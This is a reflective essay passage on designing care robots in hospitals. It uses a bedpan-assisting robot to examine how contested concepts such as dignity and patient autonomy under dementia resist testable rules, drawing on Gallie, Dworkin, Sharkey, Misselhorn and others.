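Clara and Helen are sisters, and their mother cannot leave her bed after a stroke. The robot on her ward helps her onto the bedpan, wipes her and settles her again. One evening no nurse can come for half an hour, and both sisters say the robot should help their mother now. Clara still thinks this is an indignity, though a smaller one than a wet bed, because the robot handling her mother is not aware that anybody is there. Helen thinks it is the most dignified help their mother has had since the stroke, because nobody has to see her.

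Writers on care support both sisters. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, argued in 2014 that robots can protect old people's dignity, since tiredness and overwork don't make them rude. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe report that she also thought robots can endanger it, since they cannot offer real compassion or understanding. According to *Robotics for Good Care* (2020), an opinion by the German Ethics Council, an independent advisory body, a patient who has a machine instead of a human carer may miss the calm and trust that touch can bring, but she may also feel relief, especially when she needs to be washed. The Council lists both relatedness, which is Clara's concern, and the protection of intimacy, which is Helen's, among the basic needs that give human dignity its substance, and it does not rank the two.

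As long as the sisters agree about the bedpan, tests will not reveal their disagreement. It appears when designers try to improve the robot. Clara would give it a gentle voice and have it call her mother by name. Helen would remove the voice and as many of the cameras as possible, because a machine that seems to be looking brings the embarrassment back. Designers told to make the robot "more dignified" would have to choose between these proposals.

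### Three rules that pass the same tests

Designers can also agree on every verdict so far while they have different rules in mind. Here are three simple rules for a patient who cannot leave her bed:

- **Request.** If she asks for a bedpan, by any sign, and does not take the request back, the robot brings one.
- **Need.** If she needs to relieve herself and will accept a bedpan, the robot brings one.
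- **Comfort.** If she is in discomfort or distress, the robot fetches whatever or whoever would relieve it best, provided she will accept it.

| Situation | Request | Need | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her bladder is full and she asks aloud | Brings the pan | Brings the pan | Brings the pan |
| Her bladder is full, she cannot speak, and she points at the pan | Brings the pan | Brings the pan | Brings the pan |
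| She tells a visitor about a nurse who dropped a bedpan | Stays where it is | Stays where it is | Stays where it is |
| She asks, then waves the pan away | Does not press it on her | Does not press it on her | Does not press it on her |
| It is three in the morning, her bladder is empty, and she asks for a pan because she is frightened and wants somebody to come | Brings the pan | Stays where it is | Fetches a nurse |

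The first four situations come from the bedpan tests, but they also specify whether the patient's bladder is full. The original tests left this out because everyone assumed that a woman who asks for a bedpan needs one. The rules give different results for the frightened patient because she asks for a bedpan without needing one.

It seems sensible for the robot to bring the pan and tell a nurse that she may want company. The robot can't be certain that her bladder is empty, and a wasted trip does little harm. None of the three rules leads to this answer, so the designers add the case to their tests and rewrite the rule.

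Every new test eliminates some rules, but it is worth counting how many remain. Suppose that *n* yes-or-no facts describe a situation completely, and that the robot either brings the pan or doesn't. There are 2ⁿ possible situations, and a rule gives one of two verdicts in each. If the designers have tested *k* of the situations, the number of rules that pass every test is

2^(2ⁿ − k)

Once somebody had asked, the bedpan rule and its exceptions depended on five such facts, which makes 32 possible situations. Six tests would leave 2²⁶ rules, or about 67 million, consistent with the results. Nearly all of them are absurd and no designer would write them, but the few that somebody might reasonably write, like the three above, cause trouble.

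If the designers tested all 32 situations, exactly one rule would be left, but only for the five facts they had chosen. If they then notice that it also matters whether the patient is frightened, there are 64 situations, and over four billion rules agree with all 32 tests. The agent that learned to save the most people from the tram had a similar problem, because it had no way to represent what is different about the footbridge.

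Welsh writes in his thesis that the best way to advance ethics is to make it as much like science as possible. Scientists, like designers working from test cases, have finite data that more than one theory can fit. They look for an experiment on which the rival theories predict different results. Designers can do the same by writing down a rival to their own rule and looking for a patient for whom the two rules require different treatment. Scientists also tend to prefer the simpler theory, but this preference is less useful in ethics because the simplest available rule is often Bentham's, which Welsh thinks is too simple.

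Searching for the deciding case works only if people agree on its verdict, and they may disagree when the verdict depends on a concept like dignity.

### Gallie's contested concepts

The Scottish philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some disputes over concepts never end, even though nobody in them is confused and the arguments on each side can be respectable. He called such concepts *essentially contested*, and his examples included art, democracy and social justice. Calling a country a democracy credits it with an achievement that has several parts, such as free elections and equality among citizens, and people rank the parts differently. What counts as achieving it can also change with circumstances. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word and has to defend that use against them.

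He also required the sides to share an exemplar, an original achievement that all of them admire. Without one, they might be using the same word for different things.

Dignity meets most of these conditions. Saying that a ward treats its patients with dignity is praise, and the sisters weigh the parts of dignity differently. It is less clear that dignity has an exemplar, because people seem to agree more readily on failures, such as Stafford Hospital staff leaving patients in soiled sheets, than on a model of dignified care.

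In 2004 the Swedish philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt distinguished four kinds of dignity. One is the equal worth of every human being, and the others depend on a person's rank or merit, her moral conduct, and her sense of who she is. Separating them helps when a lawyer and a nurse mean different kinds, but it doesn't help Clara and Helen, who are both worried about their mother's sense of who she is.

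The American bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that dignity is a useless concept in medical ethics because it adds nothing to respect for persons and their autonomy. The sisters can follow her advice and drop the word. Clara then says that their mother should have somebody with her who cares how she feels, and Helen says that nobody should see her undressed. Their mother can't have both, and the sisters still disagree about which she should have, so their dispute was not only about the meaning of a word.

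She can tell them which she wants. Her answer should decide how the ward helps her, but it would not show which daughter is right about dignity.

### Making a disputed concept testable

Designers who can't resolve a dispute over a concept may still be able to replace the concept with a yes-or-no question. Welsh, for example, replaces innocence with the question of whether somebody assumed a risk.

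Two people can answer the question for the same case, compare answers and see exactly where they differ. The robot can give the answer as its reason when somebody asks. Answering the question also leads to the verdicts that Welsh wanted in the surgeon and footbridge cases.

Whether someone has assumed a risk is a different question from whether they are innocent. A volunteer firefighter is innocent but has assumed a great deal of risk, while a murderer asleep at home is guilty and has assumed none. If the code uses assumed risk as a proxy for innocence, it will treat the firefighter as easier to sacrifice than the murderer.

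Welsh ran into the same difficulty when Bartneck brought up a pedestrian killed by an Uber test car. As Bartneck understood the accident, the car's software looked for people only near places such as crossings, and the pedestrian was crossing somewhere else. Welsh replied, apparently half joking, that the pedestrian had assumed the risk and deserved to die. He immediately called this harsh and not realistic, although he added that he does start to lose sympathy when somebody crosses by a blind bend with a cliff on the other side. His question had a clear answer, but he didn't accept it. To see that the answer was wrong, he had to go back to the ideas of innocence and fairness that the question was meant to replace.

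The same dispute can also come up when people try to answer the new question. Someone who crosses the road in the wrong place because the nearest crossing is a mile away has taken a risk, but people will disagree about whether she took it freely.

Testable requirements can also stand in for dignity. The designers might require the robot to close the curtain, cover the patient within a minute, and use the name she prefers. These are good requirements, and an engineer can check them, but Clara's mother could still feel humiliated even if the robot met them all. It would therefore be safer to name each requirement after the specific behavior it tests. A report could then accurately record that the robot closes the curtain, without claiming that it respects dignity, which the tests don't establish.

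In *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 248 publications and found that even the terms in their research question were contested, so they wrote working definitions. They counted something as an ethical aspect if it bore on at least one of five principles: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, justice, and explicability (roughly, being able to explain what a system does). A worry about dignity therefore counted only if it also bore on one of these. This is reasonable for a literature search, and they disclose it. They still found issues that they could not classify as either a hazard or an opportunity, some of them because the concepts were too ambiguous. They also note that "deception" sometimes implies wrongdoing, so people who agree about what a robot seal does may disagree about whether it deceives anybody.

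### Autonomy when a patient has dementia

Autonomy has seemed easier to test than dignity, because a robot can hear a patient say yes or no. Dementia makes it much harder.

While she was well, a retired headmistress wrote that she never wanted a machine to handle her body. She now has dementia and doesn't remember writing it. She smiles at the robot and uses the bedpan when it helps her, but she hits out at nurses who try to help her with it. Her family and the staff all know these facts but disagree about which kind of help respects her autonomy.

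Philosophers have argued over such patients since the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote about them in *Life's Dominion* (1993). For him, autonomy was the ability to shape one's life by one's own values. The headmistress had that ability when she wrote her note and has since lost it, so on his view carers should follow the note. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that carers have to look after the patient in front of them, who has interests of her own now and may no longer care about the values she once held. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things after they lose the ability to plan their lives, and that carers should respect this as a form of autonomy. If she is right, the staff need to know whether the headmistress fights off the nurses because they frighten her or because she still minds who sees her.

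English law doesn't resolve the case either. Under the Mental Capacity Act, whoever decides for her must consider both her past and her present wishes, and give particular attention to anything she wrote while she had capacity. The Act contains no formula for weighing these wishes. When a patient cannot give informed consent, the German Ethics Council wants relatives, nurses and doctors to help estimate her well-being from her presumed wishes. They would still have to decide whether to base those on what she wanted as a headmistress or on what she seems to want now, when she smiles at the robot.

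Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, now describes her care system, which learns how each user ranks values, as a "moral avatar", an extension of the user's own moral character. It is meant for people who are physically frail but can still make fundamental decisions about their lives, a sensible limit that excludes the headmistress.

People disagree about autonomy even when a patient is clear-headed. Misselhorn discusses the objection that autonomy should not be the guiding value in care, because every care relationship involves dependence and vulnerability. On that view, old people who strongly want to stay independent have not understood what matters in care. She replies that this risks patronising them, since their wish to decide for themselves is a genuine moral claim. Both sides could approve the same bedpan requirement despite this disagreement.

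### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have a method for dealing with conflicts between cases and principles. John Rawls described an early form of it in 1951 and later named it *reflective equilibrium*. A person starts with judgements about particular cases that she holds with some confidence, and looks for principles that would account for them. When a judgement and a principle conflict, she revises whichever seems less secure, and continues until they fit together. According to Misselhorn, the Andersons' search for a principle to settle conflicts between duties is meant to follow this method.

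In Beck's cycle the code has to change to match the expected verdict, but in reflective equilibrium the verdict may change too. Suppose the designers decided early on that a robot must never return to a patient who has said no. Later they agree that it should remind the man with the heart condition about his pill. They could write an exception for pills, or they might realise they had only ever been confident that the robot must not pester or force anybody, and correct the earlier verdict.

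Revising test cases is useful but easy to abuse, because an engineer can use it to justify deleting a test that her robot keeps failing. Any change to a verdict should therefore need approval from the people who set it, for a reason unrelated to the robot's score.

The method does much less to settle a dispute like the sisters'. Clara and Helen could each work through a hundred cases and end with views that are coherent but different. Rawls expected such disagreement among reasonable people, and Misselhorn sets out his explanation, the *burdens of judgment*. For example, moral concepts are vague and need interpretation, and how people weigh values depends on their whole life experience. She concludes that people have a right to make their own moral decisions, and that it would be paternalistic for experts to decide without the patients which features of care matter morally. Hooker and Kim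 would object at an earlier step, because the method starts from the judgements they distrust.

### Common ground and local settings

Welsh prefers to start with cases nobody disputes. He told Bartneck that a rabbi, a priest, a guru and an imam would all be content for a robot to stack the dishwasher, and that people overestimate how much morality varies. He thinks obeying the law would by itself settle a quarter or a third of ethics for designers without controversy.

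In the 1990s the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described *incompletely theorized agreements*, in which judges agree on a result without agreeing on why it is right. Clara and Helen have such an agreement about their mother's bedpan. Hospitals depend on thousands of these agreements, and a robot can work within them too.

However, how much people agree about a case depends on how it is described. Nearly everybody agrees that a patient who needs a bedpan should get one. But in a representative German survey cited by the German Ethics Council, three quarters of respondents approved of a robot that reminds people to take their medicine, while only half approved of one that helps them use the toilet. So some people who agree that somebody must help the patient no longer agree when the description specifies that the helper is a machine.

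People can also agree on a wrong verdict. In the 1980s, staff in American nursing homes commonly tied frail residents to their beds and chairs for safety. A designer who had collected uncontroversial verdicts in those homes might well have recorded that tying residents down was acceptable.

Where norms differ, Welsh suggests local settings. He compares this to installing a database in Saudi Arabia and ticking a box for Arabic, and perhaps another for rules specific to a Muslim country. A robot could cook anything in Welsh's kitchen, but it would leave out pork and oysters in a rabbi's house.

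Adjustable settings work in a kitchen because one household decides the menu. A ward has patients from thirty households, so each patient needs their own settings. For help with a bedpan, each patient can choose a nurse, the robot, or whichever comes first. The ward can offer this choice without defining dignity, which makes it the best reply for patients who are able to choose.

Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe defend letting patients choose between a machine and a nurse. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man moving a handle up and down is at once pumping water, contracting his muscles and doing his job. Lifting a patient also has more than one correct description, so one person may reasonably prefer a machine for it and another a nurse. When both descriptions are legitimate, they argue, the disagreement may be impossible to resolve, and it is better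 to let the old people themselves choose.

They also set limits on doing what people ask. A nursing home has too many people and procedures to comply with every preference, and no robot should drop someone off a balcony because she asked it to. They warn that hospitals under economic pressure may make the choice meaningless. A patient who chooses a nurse gains nothing if there is no nurse on the ward. They want political and social conditions that protect patients who don't want a machine.

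### Handing the case to a person

Settings cannot resolve the headmistress's case, because she has in effect given two conflicting sets of preferences. The remaining suggestion is to refer it to a person.

Fabio Fossa, one of the contributors to the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, observes that designers could program a machine to freeze whenever it meets a moral question, but that it would then lose much of its appeal, since people automate a task so that they don't have to attend to it. This is a fair criticism of a robot that just stops beside the bed. But the headmistress, who has a full bladder at three in the morning, doesn't need the whole dispute resolved before she gets help. The robot can call a nurse and, if none can come in time, help her as she seems to want. A dispute over a concept can usually wait for a meeting, so her family and the staff can discuss her note the next day.

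The people at the meeting are no more certain to be right about autonomy than the designers were. But they can watch her for a week, change their minds, and explain their decision to her daughter, who knows whom to hold responsible. These advantages matter even when there is no agreed answer.

The robot also has to recognise that the case is disputed. The headmistress looks on camera like a cheerful patient who is happy to use the pan, so nothing will prompt the robot to call anyone unless somebody has put the old note in her file.

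### Sharkey's case for keeping robots out

Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, draws a stronger conclusion. She grants that trying to build ethical robots is likely to teach people something about ethics, but she thinks it is more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence. Such situations contain some ambiguity, require an understanding of the social context, and have no single correct answer. A robot that decides which of an old person's activities to help with and which to prevent is clearly in such a situation. A cash machine that pays out the right amount is not, and neither is a robot that stops another robot from rolling into a hole, which she regards as a matter of safety.

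Sharkey compares the systems of her time with the psychologist Bertram Malle's account of moral competence, which requires a moral vocabulary, a system of norms, moral thought and feeling, the ability to decide and act, and the ability to discuss moral decisions with others. The gap seemed insurmountable to her. Some proponents want to build such machines and find their limits by testing them. Sharkey answers that developers are more interested in showing what a machine can do than in finding its limits, and that nobody needs to leave children with a robot nanny for long periods to learn that it would harm them.

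Part of this is out of date, since a robot with a current language model has a large moral vocabulary and can explain a decision fluently, however much or little it understands. Her main argument still holds, because some questions have no single correct answer for a better model to find.

Sharkey also objects to calling these machines ethical, because doing so may make people lose sight of the humans responsible for them. She would describe the Andersons' systems as patient reminders. Winfield comes close to agreeing with her about his own robot. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), he concedes that the answer is "not very", although he also reports that the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper thought the robot ethical in a limited sense. Nobody in this exchange disputes what the robot does, only whether the concept "ethical" applies to it. The plain description is safer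 for the same reason that "closes the curtain" is safer than "respects dignity".

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins have made similar criticisms, and the replies from people who build such machines, collected by Poulsen and colleagues, differ a good deal. Fossa argues that when a task calls for moral judgement, people can forbid machines from doing it, automate it and ignore its moral side, or give the machine some sensitivity to that side. He prefers the last. The Andersons say that there are too few carers, and that building machines that behave well is ethically better than leaving the work undone. They don't think a robot needs feelings, since feelings often lead people to behave badly, but they think it must recognise its patients' feelings. Poulsen wants robots to have only limited moral freedom, within situations that people have fixed beforehand and with safety always coming first. His example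 is a wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls but takes them back when she is about to hit something. Winfield has doubts about using such robots but defends the research as science.

Sharkey and the builders have little to argue about in the bare bedpan case. It has one correct answer, so it does not demand moral competence on her definition, and Welsh recommends starting with such cases. But a robot on a ward will meet other cases too, and may go straight from a clear-headed woman who wants a pan to the headmistress. To follow Sharkey's advice, designers would have to decide at what point in the task the robot stops. The urine-sampling robot that van Wynsberghe proposed shows one way to do this. As Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe describe it, the robot travels to the patient's room by itself, but a nurse has to confirm her own presence before it collects the sample, and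 she then decides where the sample goes. A bedpan robot could similarly wait at the curtain until a nurse arrives.

How much harm the patient suffers when the robot waits outside the curtain depends on whether a nurse is coming. If one is on her way, the patient waits a few minutes and gets help from a person. If nobody is free, the patient wets the bed, and in that case even Clara would send the robot in. But the hospital has some control over which of these happens. A manager who buys robots because the night shift is short of nurses may cut the shift again once the robots work well, and the robots will then be partly the cause of the shortage that justified buying them.
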